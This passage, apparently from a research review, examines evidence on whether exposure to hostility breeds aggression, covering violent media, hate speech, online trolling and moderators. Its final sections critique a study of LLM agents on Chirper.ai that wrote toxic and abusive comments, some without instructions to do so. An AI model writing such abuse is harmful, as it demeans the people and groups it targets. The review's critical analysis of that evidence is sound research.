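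The corrected version included 78 studies with 7,668 participants. On a simple average, weapons increased aggressive thoughts, hostile interpretations and aggression, but not angry feelings. Some of these averages did not hold up when the researchers adjusted for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones.

Benjamin also suspected that researchers close to Berkowitz found the effect more easily than others did. Benjamin (2018), in *Research Confidential*, compared the two groups' experiments on strongly provoked participants. The average effect on aggression was 0.51 standard deviations in studies by researchers connected with Berkowitz and 0.19 in studies by others, and only the first was reliably above zero. Benjamin took this as a sign of an allegiance effect. But both averages are imprecise. The gap of 0.32 between them has a margin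 of error of about 0.5, so chance could easily have produced it.

Benjamin found no such gap for aggressive thoughts. This offers limited reassurance because there were few experiments by outsiders to compare with. *Postscript to the Preceding* (Benjamin, 2024) notes that almost all the experiments on weapons and aggressive thoughts came from the model's main theorists and their students or associates. Benjamin had worked on some of these experiments and had written favourable reviews of the weapons effect. By 2019, when he wrote *A brief outline of my road to weapons effect skepticism*, he was no longer confident that the effect was real.

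Others still defend it. *The Weapons Effect*, a review chapter, concludes that seeing a weapon, even a toy one, can increase aggression in people of all ages, whether or not they have been provoked. Together, the experiments give some support for a link between weapons and aggressive thoughts, but only weak support for a link with aggressive behaviour.

### The episode outside the laboratory

*Human aggression in everyday life* (2024) tested whether the model's sequence occurs in daily life. Over two weeks, 403 people answered 7,558 questionnaires about themselves, their situations and their aggression. Their answers supported the model's first step, from personal and situational inputs to an aggressive internal state. This design captures real provocations, which laboratories can only imitate. But an angry person may remember a conversation as more provoking than it was, and questionnaires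 cannot reveal that.

The results for violent games in daily life are less consistent. Kersten and Greitemeyer (2021), in *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, asked regular players to fill in a questionnaire before and after each gaming session for two weeks. In their first study, players tended to report more aggressive feelings after violent games than after other games. In the second, the violence of the game made no difference. In both studies, players' moods improved after playing. Kersten and Greitemeyer think some players mistake this better mood for a release of aggression.

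### How large is the effect of violent games?

The longest argument about the model concerns the size of the effect of violent games on aggressive behaviour. The disputed estimates are mostly correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a 2010 meta-analysis covering about 130,000 participants, Anderson and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.19 and concluded that publication bias had little influence. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist and leading critic of this research, pooled 101 studies of children and adolescents in 2015 and estimated the effect at 0.06, which he considered minimal.

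Part of the disagreement is about how to correct for missing studies. Small studies give erratic results, so if journals print mainly the positive ones, small published studies will show larger effects than big ones do. One correction fits a line through the published results:

effect = b₀ + b₁ × SE

Here SE is a study's standard error, which is larger for smaller studies. The intercept b₀ estimates the effect a perfectly precise study would find. Suppose studies with a standard error of 0.2 find an average effect of 0.4, and studies with a standard error of 0.1 find 0.25. The line through those two points gives a corrected effect of 0.1 at a standard error of zero. The correction can be too large if the effects in small studies really are larger, for example because those studies used more intense games.

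Joseph Hilgard applied corrections for publication bias to the 2010 data. *The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments* reports that some experimental effects fell as low as zero, and that the effect on aggressive behaviour became too small for a single experiment to detect. The correlations in one-time surveys mostly survived, but they cannot show that the games caused the aggression. Anderson, Bushman and Sven Kepes replied with their own reanalysis. On the blog Crystal Prison Zone (2017), Hilgard wrote that both sides now accepted that there was some publication bias. They still disagreed on whether there was a little bias and a medium effect or a lot of bias and no effect, and the answer depended partly on the choice of correction.

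New experiments avoid the problem of missing studies if researchers publish them whatever they find. In one, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio*, varied both the violence and the difficulty of a game, and neither affected aggressive behaviour. (The digit ratio, which compares the lengths of two fingers, is a rough indicator of exposure to testosterone before birth. It made no difference either.)

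In the same year, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein published a preregistered survey of about 1,000 British teenagers aged 14 and 15. They judged the violence of each game from official ratings instead of asking the players, and they asked parents or carers about the teenagers' aggressive behaviour. Playing violent games was not associated with aggression. This design avoids a common error, in which aggressive teenagers describe both their games and themselves as more violent, but a one-time survey can't detect slow changes.

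Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele argued in 2019 that the results of the competing meta-analyses agree more than the researchers on each side thought. Each side had focused on the average effect and whether it differed significantly from zero. Mathur and VanderWeele instead estimated how the true effects vary across settings. In all the meta-analyses they examined, violent games increased aggressive behaviour in the great majority of settings, but the increase was nearly always quite small. Their conclusion fits most of the figures, but it depends on how trustworthy the underlying studies are.

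### Do the effects build up?

Testing the long-term cycle requires studies that follow people over time. In 2018, Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull pooled such studies and, after adjusting for several other influences, estimated an effect of 0.08. This means that young people whose violent video game play was one standard deviation above average later scored about 0.08 standard deviations higher on aggression. In Scientific American, Hull called the effect worth paying attention to, while Ferguson called it so small as to be essentially meaningless. Ferguson put it at less than 1% of the variation in aggression (0.08 squared is 0.0064).

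A later analysis of 28 samples, with about 21,000 young people, produced a correlation of 0.059 and no evidence of publication bias. Effects were smaller in studies that followed people for longer. This is a problem for the model, because scripts and hostile expectations should accumulate with continued exposure. However, a longer gap gives other influences more time to intervene. *Violent Media and Hostile Appraisals* also reported a stronger link between violent media and hostile interpretations at older ages. This could reflect years of exposure, but people of different ages differ in many other ways, so it is weak evidence of a build-up.

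Aggression may also lead people to violent media. Dou and Zhang (2025), in *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression*, surveyed 259 Chinese junior high school students three times in a year. More exposure at the first survey predicted more aggression at the second, and more aggression at the second predicted more exposure at the third. This spiral resembles Daniel's drift toward aggressive company. However, their statistical method doesn't fully separate changes within a student from lasting differences between students, so some of the apparent spiral could come from students who were more aggressive, and more attracted to violence, throughout the year.

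Exposure and aggression can be correlated for reasons other than desensitisation. Yao and colleagues asked 547 Chinese undergraduates about violent games, aggression, anger, hostility and moral disengagement (finding excuses for harmful acts). Anger, hostility and moral disengagement together accounted for the whole statistical link between games and aggression. The survey did not establish which of these factors came first, and it did not measure desensitisation, but it does show that other parts of the model can explain such a correlation.

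### The Catalyst Model and the defenders' replies

Ferguson's alternative, the Catalyst Model, gives violent media a much smaller role. As Dou and Zhang describe it, aggression comes from causes such as personality and violence in the family, and media violence influences only the style of an aggressive act. Under this model, a man with an aggressive temperament and a violent father would fight whether or not he watched violent films, though he might copy a move from one. Dou and Zhang cite an experiment from this side of the debate in which players of violent and nonviolent games did not differ significantly in aggression. Aggression was closely related to aggressive traits, exposure to domestic violence and gender.

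Under the Catalyst Model, but not the General Aggression Model, the link between media violence and aggression should disappear once researchers control for personality and family. In the analysis by Prescott and colleagues, a small link of 0.08 remained, which counts against the strictest version of the Catalyst Model. But questionnaires measure temperament and family life imperfectly, so a small link could remain even if violent media had no effect.

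The dispute is mainly about media violence. Ferguson doubts that watching or playing at violence makes people aggressive, but the Catalyst Model treats real violence at home as a cause of aggression. Being insulted also differs from watching a stranger insult someone else. Failing to find effects of violent games therefore does little to weaken Anderson and Bushman's claim about provocation.

Defenders of the General Aggression Model reply that experiments, surveys and longitudinal studies all point in the same direction. Kersten and Greitemeyer add that when the typical effect is not large, some studies will miss it by chance. This is true, but it also weakens the evidence from the early experiments, which were too small to detect a small effect reliably yet often reported one. Some defenders also compare the entertainment industry's resistance with the campaigns of other industries whose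 products cause harm, but even a fair comparison would not help establish whether the correlation is nearer 0.19 or 0.06.

Another reply is based on expert opinion. In *Consensus on Media Violence Effects*, Anderson, Andrighetto and colleagues reanalysed a survey of researchers and others, and reported high agreement that screen violence causes aggression. They found no such agreement about violence in print, which researchers have studied much less.

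## What does reading hostile language do to people?

Most research on films and games concerns violence that people watch or act out. Agents mostly receive text, so people who read insults and hate speech online are a closer human comparison. Some researchers also measure what these readers write afterwards, which is the outcome recorded for agents.

Suppose Ewa reads a long thread of insults about immigrants and then posts an insult of her own. Any of four processes could have led her to post the same comment, word for word. She may have stopped noticing how nasty such remarks are (desensitisation), or the thread may have brought hostile thoughts to mind (priming). She may have concluded that this is how people talk on the site (imitation of a perceived norm). Or someone in the thread may have insulted her, and she hit back (retaliation).

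### Do people stop minding hate speech?

Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018) argue in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* that people who often encounter hate speech react to it less strongly. They ran two surveys and an experiment in Poland, described by The Journalist's Resource in *Hate speech breeds hate, says new research* (2017). In the first survey, 1,007 adults rated six examples of hate speech against Muslims and LGBT people on a seven-point scale from "not at all offensive" to "strongly offensive". They also reported how often they came across such language and whether they would accept a member of these groups as a neighbour, colleague or relative.

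People who met hate speech often found it less offensive, and people who found it less offensive were more prejudiced. But when the researchers held offensiveness ratings constant, frequent exposure went with *less* prejudice, which they could not explain. This matters because the overall link between exposure and prejudice has two parts:

total = direct + (a × b)

Here *a* is the link from exposure to lower sensitivity, and *b* is the link from lower sensitivity to prejudice. If *a* and *b* were both 0.4 and the direct link from exposure to prejudice were −0.16, the total would be zero. Heavily exposed people would then be no more prejudiced than anyone else, even though exposure was still linked to prejudice through lower sensitivity.

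The other survey asked 682 teenagers about refugees and Muslims, and in it more exposure to hate speech did go with more prejudice. Lower sensitivity to hate speech accounted for the link, but lower sensitivity to social norms did not. ISRA, a society for research on aggression, notes in *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice* that the pattern was strongest in this group. Neither survey rules out that prejudiced people spend more time where hate speech is common and never found it very offensive.

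The experiment avoids that problem. Thirty-nine students read forum pages containing hate speech and 36 read harmless comments. According to International Business Times, the students thought they were assessing the look and readability of the pages. Everyone then answered the questions about accepting minorities, and then rated the hateful comments. The students who had read hate speech were more prejudiced and found the comments less offensive.

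The order of these steps weakens the case for desensitisation. The exposed students had already seen the comments they rated and the other students had not, so the exposed students' lower ratings could reflect familiarity with those particular comments. The study would have needed new comments to show whether the desensitisation was general. The exposed students also answered the questions about minorities before rating the comments, only minutes after reading the hate speech. Hostile thoughts still fresh in their minds could have raised their prejudice without any desensitisation.

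*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 55 studies, found an effect on prejudice of about half a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.93. Madriaza and colleagues give the effect a minus sign and interpret it as a fall in the intention to discriminate, the opposite of what Soral and colleagues reported. The questions measured acceptance, so a lower score may have meant more prejudice.

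The wider evidence in the meta-analysis is also weak. Across eight experiments, exposure to hate made attitudes to the targeted groups 0.41 standard deviations more negative on average. Without the most extreme experiment the average was 0.19, and a correction for publication bias changed it to −0.11 (−0.55 to 0.32), though eight studies are too few for a reliable correction. Only two experiments measured aversion to the hateful content itself, and their average effect was 0.03, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.3. That interval fits strong desensitisation and strong sensitisation equally well, so it gives little support to Madriaza and colleagues' suggestion that hate spreads easily because people exposed to it feel no extra revulsion.

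The closest thing to a replication of the Polish experiment is *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand others' pain* (Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues, 2023), by an overlapping team. The researchers scanned the brains of 30 Poles. Half read hateful comments about Arab and Muslim migrants, and half read similarly bad-tempered comments that attacked no minority, on topics such as the economy. Everyone then read stories about Polish and Arab men, some of whom were in physical pain. In the group that had read hateful comments, activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a region involved in taking another person's perspective, was lower during the painful stories than during the painless ones. The other group showed no reliable difference.

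The result was the same for Polish and Arab characters, which suggests an effect broader than dislike of one group. However, the comments had no reliable effect on the brain regions most closely linked to sharing another person's pain. Participants' ratings of their own empathy differed little (3.23 after hateful comments and 3.55 after the others, on a scale from 1 to 4), and with 15 people in each group that gap could easily be chance. The hateful comments may therefore have changed perspective-taking, but there is little sign that they made people feel less for others.

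Desensitisation may also depend on the kind of hostility. Rinat Meerson, Kevin Koban and Jörg Matthes surveyed Austrians twice in 2023, about two months apart. Barr reports in an article for the University of Vienna that people who saw more vulgar or rude posts were less supportive of moderating them, but showed no such tolerance of discriminatory posts or threats. Habituation is also faster for weak stimuli than for strong ones. But people who saw more hostility of any kind were more likely to reply to it directly, by comment or private message. By contrast, Madriaza and colleagues cite other studies in which bystanders who often saw hate intervened less.

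### Do toxic posts lead people to write more of them?

*Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) tested writing directly, whereas the Polish participants did not have to write anything. The researchers recruited 667 Americans online and gave them either an easy or a hard five-minute quiz. People who took the hard version answered an average of only 1.9 of the 15 questions correctly, and then learned that the average score was supposedly eight. A mood questionnaire confirmed that the hard quiz left people angrier, more tense and more depressed.

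The participants then read an article urging women to vote for Hillary Clinton and had to leave at least one comment. The first three comments under the article were innocuous for some participants and troll posts for others, including one that called Clinton a "soon-to-be felon". Two raters who did not know which condition each participant was in decided which of the new comments were trolling, a category that included insults, sarcasm and irrelevant remarks.

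When people took an easy quiz and saw innocuous comments, 35% of the new comments they wrote were trolling. The figure was 47% when they saw troll posts instead, 49% when they took a hard quiz instead, and 68% when they did both. If the two influences multiplied the odds of trolling, the combined figure would be about 61%, and the difference from the observed 68% was not statistically significant.

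The four explanations don't easily account for the effect of the quiz, because word puzzles contain no hostility to get used to, imitate or avenge. The effect fits the General Aggression Model, in which an unpleasant feeling from any source can contribute to aggression. Hostile posts may also increase aggression partly by making people feel bad. In two experiments in the meta-analysis, exposure to hate raised depressive symptoms by about 1.1 standard deviations.

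Cheng and colleagues suggest that some readers already disliked the article, and that the earlier troll posts showed them it was acceptable to say so bluntly. This is the norm explanation, but the experiment did not measure what participants thought was acceptable, and primed hostility predicts the same increase. Retaliation is less likely because the troll posts attacked a politician and her supporters rather than the participant, though some participants who supported her may still have felt insulted.

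### Sixteen million comments on CNN.com

Cheng and colleagues also analysed 16.5 million comments posted on CNN.com between December 2012 and August 2013. They counted a comment as trolling if another user had flagged it as abusive, which happened to 3.5% of comments.

The risk that a post would be flagged rose steeply with the number of flagged posts already in the thread. The analysis covered threads of at least five posts and users who were new to the thread. If none of the first four posts had been flagged, the fifth was flagged 2% of the time. The figure was 7% with one flagged post and 49% with four. A single flagged post raised the risk more if it was the most recent of the four.

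Much of this increase probably has causes other than reading hostile posts. An inflammatory story attracts angry people, who would have been rude anyway, and a thread full of abuse may attract readers who are quick to flag. A rough comparison with the experiment supports this explanation. In the experiment, three troll posts multiplied the odds of trolling by about 1.7. On CNN.com, in discussions matched for topic, weekday and length, the odds that a later post was flagged were about 4.4 times as high when the first three posts had all been flagged as when none had (7.1% against 1.7%). Trolling was also defined differently in the two settings, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much these other causes contribute.

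Another comparison separates the explanations better. Cheng and colleagues matched discussions that began with a flagged post to discussions that did not. They left out posts by the first poster, by anyone who had replied to the first post directly or through a chain of replies, and by users whose posts had been flagged or deleted before. Of the remaining posts, 3.1% were flagged in discussions that began with a flagged post, compared with 1.7% in the others. Retaliation against the first poster cannot easily explain this difference, although some people may have been responding to others who joined later.

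The effects also carried over into new discussions, but weakly. Users who had taken part in a thread where somebody else's post was flagged had a 2.2% chance that their next post, in another discussion, would be flagged, compared with 1.7% for users from a clean thread in the same original discussion. The difference was larger for users whose own post had been flagged (4.6% against 2.1%), so behaving badly predicted later trolling better than seeing others do so. These users were most likely to be flagged again if they posted within five minutes, and the risk declined as more time passed. That pattern resembles a passing mood or priming more than lasting desensitisation, although it could also arise because people with better self-control wait longer before posting.

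Cheng and colleagues then tried to predict which posts would be flagged, scoring each method on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the preceding posts scored 0.74, those based on a user's overall history of flagged posts scored 0.66, and those based on all the information combined scored 0.78. The preceding posts were therefore a better predictor than the user's history, though the history was still informative. *PsyPost* reports a study of 6.3 million Reddit users in which people active in partisan forums also tended to be more toxic in non-political discussions. Observational studies of contagion have to distinguish people who are already more toxic from people whom the discussion made more toxic.

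### Copying one's own side

*How social media users adopt the toxic behaviors of ingroup and outgroup accounts* (Zoizner and Levy, 2025) examined about a million tweets by 12,481 users, and six million by the accounts they followed, in Israel during 2023, a year of intense political conflict. Toxicity from a user's own political side was the main predictor of the user's own toxicity. The association with toxicity from the other side was smaller and less consistent. If retaliation drove most online toxicity, hostility from opponents should have mattered more than hostility from allies.

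This favours imitation over retaliation, at least among people reading their feeds. Following a rude opponent is different from being insulted by one, so the study is not a strong test of how people respond to a personal attack. Zoizner and Levy also found that impoliteness from a user's own side went with more intolerance toward political groups, as well as more impoliteness. Copying tone alone would not produce the intolerance. The data are observational, so people and their allies may become harsher together because they are reacting to the same events.

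Other work suggests that people adjust to local standards. *From Toxicity to Conformity* (2025), a study of Telegram groups, cites research by Rajadesingan and colleagues in which users of political forums on Reddit quickly adapted to each forum's norms. In *Media of Contempt* (2020), Soral, Liu and Bilewicz surveyed Polish adults twice, six months apart. Those who relied on social media for news considered anti-Muslim hate speech more normal and were more prejudiced against Muslims than those who relied on traditional media. Seeing hate speech as normal could account for part of the difference in prejudice. This is hard to reconcile with the teenagers' survey, where sensitivity to norms explained nothing. But the Polish study measured both perceived norms and prejudice in the second survey, so prejudice may have shaped people's idea of what is normal.

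People can also misjudge what is normal. SciTechDaily describes research by Angela Lee and colleagues (2025) in which Americans overestimated how many social media users post harmful content, because a small number of prolific accounts produce most of it. Readers who imitate what seems normal may therefore be copying a small minority.

However, approval does not always encourage more hostility. In *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness*, Yang, Lange and colleagues (2025) followed people who had posted hateful messages on Gab, where such messages are common. After receiving likes and supportive replies, these people became less toxic in the short term. This is the opposite of what we would expect if hostility spreads because others reward it.

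### Randomised evidence from the field

Experimenters can rarely send people hate speech to see whether they pass it on. In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) instead tested messages discouraging it. They studied 73,136 Nigerian users of X who had engaged with ethnic hate speech, and randomly made about half eligible for video advertisements in which celebrities discouraged such speech. Over 20 weeks, the eligible users posted and reposted 2.5% less hate than the others. The estimated reduction among those who actually received an advertisement was 5.5%.

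The eligible users also posted 4.6% less overall. Hate posts therefore fell no faster than other posts, and there is no sign that any given post became less likely to be hateful. In the terms used for agents, the number of toxic messages fell, but per-reply risk did not clearly fall.

Jahani and colleagues also tested whether hate spreads from person to person. If it does, users should post less of it when more of their contacts are eligible for the videos. The study found no such effect, but the test was weak because only about 3% of the accounts that participants reposted belonged to the experiment, and the videos had changed those accounts' behaviour only slightly.

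Jahani and colleagues did find an indirect effect among the audiences of 400 widely reposted accounts. When more of an account's audience was eligible for the videos, people outside the experiment also became less likely to repost its hateful messages. They attribute this to the platform's ranking system, which probably showed the messages to fewer people once reposts fell. Hateful messages can therefore spread more or less widely without any change in how individuals react to them.

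There is little direct experimental evidence on the effects of hostile messages themselves. The meta-analysis by Madriaza and colleagues includes two observational studies in which hateful comments tended to follow other hateful comments, with an average effect of 0.51 standard deviations. In its only experiment on whether exposure makes people post or share hate, Muslims in Germany saw anti-Muslim messages. The effect was 0.15 (−0.24 to 0.54), which is consistent with anything from a small decrease to a moderate increase.

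### People who read abuse for a living

Content moderators, who review posts that may break a platform's rules, are the closest human comparison to an agent that reads toxic messages all day. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a paper about protecting people who test AI systems for harmful behaviour, draws on research about moderators. It describes emotional desensitisation as an adaptation that seems to develop naturally with exposure. One recommended safeguard is to keep an emotional distance at work while strengthening normal reactions to distressing events outside it. This assumes that people can limit their numbness to one setting, much as a habituated animal still responds to a new stimulus.

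Moderators report more than numbness. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) lists anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, including intrusive memories of what moderators have seen. These symptoms suggest that exposure does not simply weaken reactions, since moderators should then feel relief after long service. A moderator may feel little while judging a post but be troubled by it at home.

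Moderators are an imperfect comparison in other ways. Much of the worst material is images and videos, such as beheadings and animal cruelty. Moderators also judge posts under written rules and seldom reply to them, so they have little chance at work to imitate or retaliate. Many of the measures concern wellbeing. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, for example, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company about distress, secondary trauma and wellbeing. Such scores don't measure whether moderators have become more lenient. Researchers could test this by putting the same posts in moderators' queues in their first week and a year later, and comparing the decisions with those of new recruits.

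### Designs that could separate the four explanations

To help distinguish desensitisation from imitation, researchers could ask people to read either hostile comments or equally unpleasant but non-hateful ones, then rate how offensive they find a set of new insults. If hostile comments desensitise readers, the people who read them should give milder ratings. Imitation could occur without this change, since someone could find an insult as offensive as ever and still post one to fit in. Milder ratings alone would not show that people felt less, so researchers would also need to measure bodily reactions.

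Primed hostility should affect how people interpret remarks that could be friendly or rude, and it should fade quickly. The test should therefore have some people answer at once and others the next day. It should also use an unrelated topic and a forum with different members, so that readers have less reason to think the old norms apply.

Researchers can test imitation by showing readers the same hostile comments with either many likes or many dislikes. If readers write more insults when the comments have many likes, perceived approval must matter. Asking readers what most users would consider acceptable would show whether their idea of the norm had changed.

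An experiment could test for retaliation by varying who is insulted and who receives the reply. The same insult could be addressed to the participant or to a stranger, and the participant could then reply to either the attacker or someone uninvolved. Hostility only toward the attacker would point to retaliation, while hostility toward the uninvolved person would need another explanation, such as priming, a bad mood or a belief that everyone on the site is rude.

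These influences can also reinforce one another. PsyPost (2021) describes a simulation by Bilewicz and Soral in which people become desensitised to hate speech, grow more prejudiced and follow their neighbours' norms. In such a system, people who imitate hate speech expose others to it. An experiment on isolated readers would not measure this feedback, so researchers would also need to randomise whole discussions, as Cheng and colleagues did when they ran eight separate copies of the comment section for each condition.

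## What did the Chirper.ai study find about cumulative toxic exposure?

The Chirper.ai study, like the analysis of comments on CNN.com, looks for effects of hostility in records of ordinary activity. Coppolillo and colleagues concluded that accumulated exposure makes agents more likely to respond toxically. However, their curves show the chance that an agent has written at least one toxic comment. That chance can rise even if the risk per reply stays the same, so the curves can't show whether exposure changed the agents.

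### The agents and their records

Coppolillo and colleagues released the study on 3 January 2026 and revised it on 20 January. They obtained 10.42 million posts and comments written by about 75,000 agents that more than 30,000 people had created. They kept only the English texts, about 8 million, because their toxicity classifier is less reliable in other languages.

Most of the agents ran on models that were already old by the time of the study, so newer models might behave differently. Nous-Capybara, an open model with 34 billion parameters, wrote 48% of the content. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2022, wrote 34.7%, and GPT-4 wrote 0.3%.

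Exposure was hard to measure because the platform does not document how it chooses what agents see. The researchers first assumed that an agent sees everything posted by the accounts it follows, but exposure measured this way had no meaningful relationship to what agents liked or commented on. They therefore counted a post as exposure only if the agent commented on it. An agent that read a hundred insults without commenting would have no recorded exposure, and an agent's exposure count is roughly a count of its comments.

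The definition of toxicity is also loose. In *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), an earlier study of the platform, more than 97% of the content scored below 0.5 for toxicity. If Detoxify's scores are spread similarly, a rule that labels the top tenth as toxic must include some fairly mild remarks. The cut-off can greatly affect how many agents count as toxic. Under the top-tenth rule, 61% of the agents in the study by Coppolillo and colleagues had written at least one toxic comment. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) used a different classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 and found at least one toxic post from 31% of the agents it studied on the same platform.

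### What the study reported

Coppolillo and colleagues estimated the probability that an agent had produced a toxic comment by the time it had been exposed to a given number of posts, up to 150. The probability rose steadily and reached 1 at around 150 posts. It rose with exposure to both toxic and non-toxic posts, but was significantly higher for toxic posts. It was also higher for a mixture of the two than for non-toxic posts alone (p = 0.01).

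The researchers then split the toxic posts into a medium band, between the 90th and 95th percentiles of toxicity, and a high band, above the 95th. The curves for both bands rose to 1 by about 50 posts and did not differ significantly (p > 0.1). Coppolillo and colleagues suggest that, once a post is toxic enough, making it more toxic has little further effect.

The researchers also tried to predict which agents had ever written a toxic comment, using only the number of toxic posts each had commented on. Four standard methods were each right about 87% of the time. Guessing "yes" for every agent would have been right 61% of the time.

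Finally, Coppolillo and colleagues asked another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether the agents' descriptions called for toxic content. About 68% of the agents that had written toxic comments had no such instruction. The researchers think this supports the idea that exposure plays a role.

### Why the curve rises when nothing changes

If an agent's per-reply risk stays at *p*, its chance of at least one toxic comment in *n* comments is

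P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Comments written | Fixed risk of 3% | Fixed risk of 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 46% |
| 50 | 78% | 95% |
| 150 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Rates like these are realistic for Chirper.ai. *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that 31% of the agents with non-abusive descriptions posted some abuse, and that on average 4.87% of what each of those agents wrote was abusive.

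A cumulative curve can rise while an agent is becoming less toxic. If the risk falls steadily from 5% to 1% over 150 comments, the chance of at least one toxic comment by the end is 99%. The chance is the same if the risk rises from 1% to 5%, because the order of the risks does not affect the final figure. Coppolillo and colleagues tested their curves with the Mann–Kendall test, which checks whether a series tends to rise. A cumulative curve would show a rising trend on this test whether the agent was becoming more toxic, becoming less toxic or staying the same.

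The published curve reaches 1, but if 39% of agents never wrote a toxic comment, a curve that included every agent throughout would level off at 0.61. Coppolillo and colleagues call the curve a cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives the proportion of cases that have occurred by a given point. If they calculated it only for agents that wrote at least one toxic comment, it had to reach 1 eventually, whatever caused the toxicity.

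Alternatively, the curve may show, among agents with a given number of comments, the share that had written at least one toxic comment. It could then reach 1 if the 39% had made too few comments to be counted at 150. A fixed 3% risk per comment would produce almost the same result, because 99 in 100 agents would have written at least one toxic comment by their 150th. On either reading, the curve could reach 1 even if exposure had no effect.

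Coppolillo and colleagues compare their curve with earlier findings about people, including those in *Susceptibility to Unreliable Information Sources* (Ye, Luceri and colleagues, 2023), which examined how often Twitter users encountered a news source before first sharing a link to it. Ye and colleagues calculated the probability of sharing at each number of exposures by dividing the cases in which a user shared the source by all cases with that number of exposures, including those in which the user never shared it. This probability rose by 6.4 percentage points per unit of log exposure in one dataset and 4.2 in the other.

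Including people who never shared a source improves the curve, but it still doesn't give the risk at each exposure. The calculation for ten exposures leaves out a user who shared a source at the fiftieth exposure, even though that user had also seen it a tenth time without sharing it.

### Activity can also explain the comparisons

Comparing the curves for toxic and non-toxic posts doesn't control for activity, even though both rise with it. Toxic posts are rarer, so the same count represents more activity. Suppose a tenth of the posts an agent comments on are toxic, and each of its comments has a 3% chance of being toxic, whatever the post. By its tenth toxic post it has written about 100 comments, and the chance that at least one is toxic is 95%. By its tenth non-toxic post it has written only about 11, and the chance is 28%. The toxic curve would be far higher even though the toxicity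 of the posts didn't affect the agent's replies.

This explanation applies if the curves count toxic comments on any post. If each curve counts only comments on its own kind of post, the gap may arise because agents respond more toxically when the post they are commenting on is toxic. That effect would be real but immediate, and it need not build up with repeated exposure.

The same arithmetic could explain the result for medium and high toxicity. Each band covers about one text in twenty, so equal counts represent roughly equal activity and the two curves should nearly coincide. They should also reach 1 at a lower count than the curve for all posts, as they did. Extra toxicity may still make no difference to agents above some level, but the result would look much the same without such a level.

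The study's prediction accuracy of 87% is also possible without any cumulative effect. Suppose half of all agents write 10 comments and half write 150, and each comment has a 3% chance of being toxic, regardless of exposure. Agents in the first group meet about 1 toxic post each, and those in the second about 15. A prediction that only agents who met more than five toxic posts have written a toxic comment would be right about 86% of the time. About 63% of agents would write at least one toxic comment, close to the study's 61%. The real distribution of activity is more complicated than in this example.

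As the study describes them, its predictions use the number of toxic posts in an agent's recorded history, which can include posts the agent encountered after its first toxic comment. They are therefore not forecasts, which would use exposure up to a certain date to predict comments written after it.

How often agents comment also dominates the study's correlations, because agents that comment more have higher counts in every category. The number of toxic comments that agents wrote on toxic posts correlated at 0.749 with the number of toxic posts they had encountered. The corresponding figure for non-toxic posts was almost the same, at 0.745. The number of non-toxic comments on toxic posts correlated much more strongly with the number of toxic posts, at 0.957. Each of these correlations also compares a total with a part of that total, because the researchers counted only posts that had received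 a comment.

### Which agents meet toxic posts?

Agents that see many toxic posts may differ from equally active agents that see few, because agents on Chirper.ai partly choose what they see. The software repeatedly prompts each agent to pick an action, and according to Hashemi and Macy the options include searching for posts by keyword, looking at trending posts and replying. An agent with the persona of an angry political commentator may search for arguments and then write angry comments. Its persona would then explain both its exposure and its toxicity.

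Human creators can also interfere. Zhu and colleagues note that the platform lets creators direct their agents to comment on particular posts. A creator who enjoys watching bots argue could send an agent to one abusive post after another.

Agents also comment selectively, so the posts they comment on are a biased sample of those they see. Zhu and colleagues found that posts containing insults received 12% fewer comments than posts without them, and harassing posts received 15% fewer. Posts with profanity received 17% more. If agents tend not to comment on personal attacks, the Chirper.ai measure of exposure will miss many of them. It would also miss an agent that responded to repeated hostility by no longer replying to abuse.

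Agents' personas were strongly related to abuse in Zhu and colleagues' data. The roughly 15% of agents with abusive descriptions wrote 56% of the harassing posts and comments, on average about seven times as many per agent as those with non-abusive descriptions. A simulation described in FBK Magazine's *For a Human-Centered AI* also found that assigned personality was the main source of antisocial behaviour, with no evidence that one agent's conduct provoked the other's.

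This problem remains even though 68% of toxic agents had no instruction to be toxic, because a description can imply hostility without requesting it, for example by calling an agent a ruthless critic. The question put to Gemini also covered sexual content, suicidal thoughts and conspiracy theories, and most of the descriptions Gemini identified as toxic concerned sexual content. The share of toxic agents with no instruction to *insult* anyone may therefore be higher than 68%. But some of their toxic comments may have been sexual rather than hostile, and research on human aggression would have little bearing on those.

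Coppolillo and colleagues describe the 68% as in line with earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, but the two studies report different proportions. The 68% is the share of toxic agents that had innocent descriptions, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that 31% of agents with innocent descriptions posted abuse. Both studies show that agents can be toxic without being instructed to be, but neither identifies the cause. If most agents have innocent descriptions, many toxic agents will have them too, even if abusive descriptions greatly increase the risk of toxicity.

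The underlying model is another possible cause. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), which also uses Chirper.ai data, reports that the platform ran its agents on a pool of models. Some models refuse to write abuse more often than others. If the models that refuse less often also comment more, the agents running on them will have both more exposure and more toxic comments.

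### Induced and spontaneous toxicity

Coppolillo and colleagues also tried to separate toxicity that a toxic post provokes from toxicity that appears without one. They calculated two rates for each agent. Let *T* be the number of toxic posts it commented on, *a* the number of its toxic comments on those posts, and *b* the number of its toxic comments on non-toxic posts. The Influence-Driven Toxic Response Rate is

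ITRR = a / T

and the Spontaneous Toxic Response Rate is

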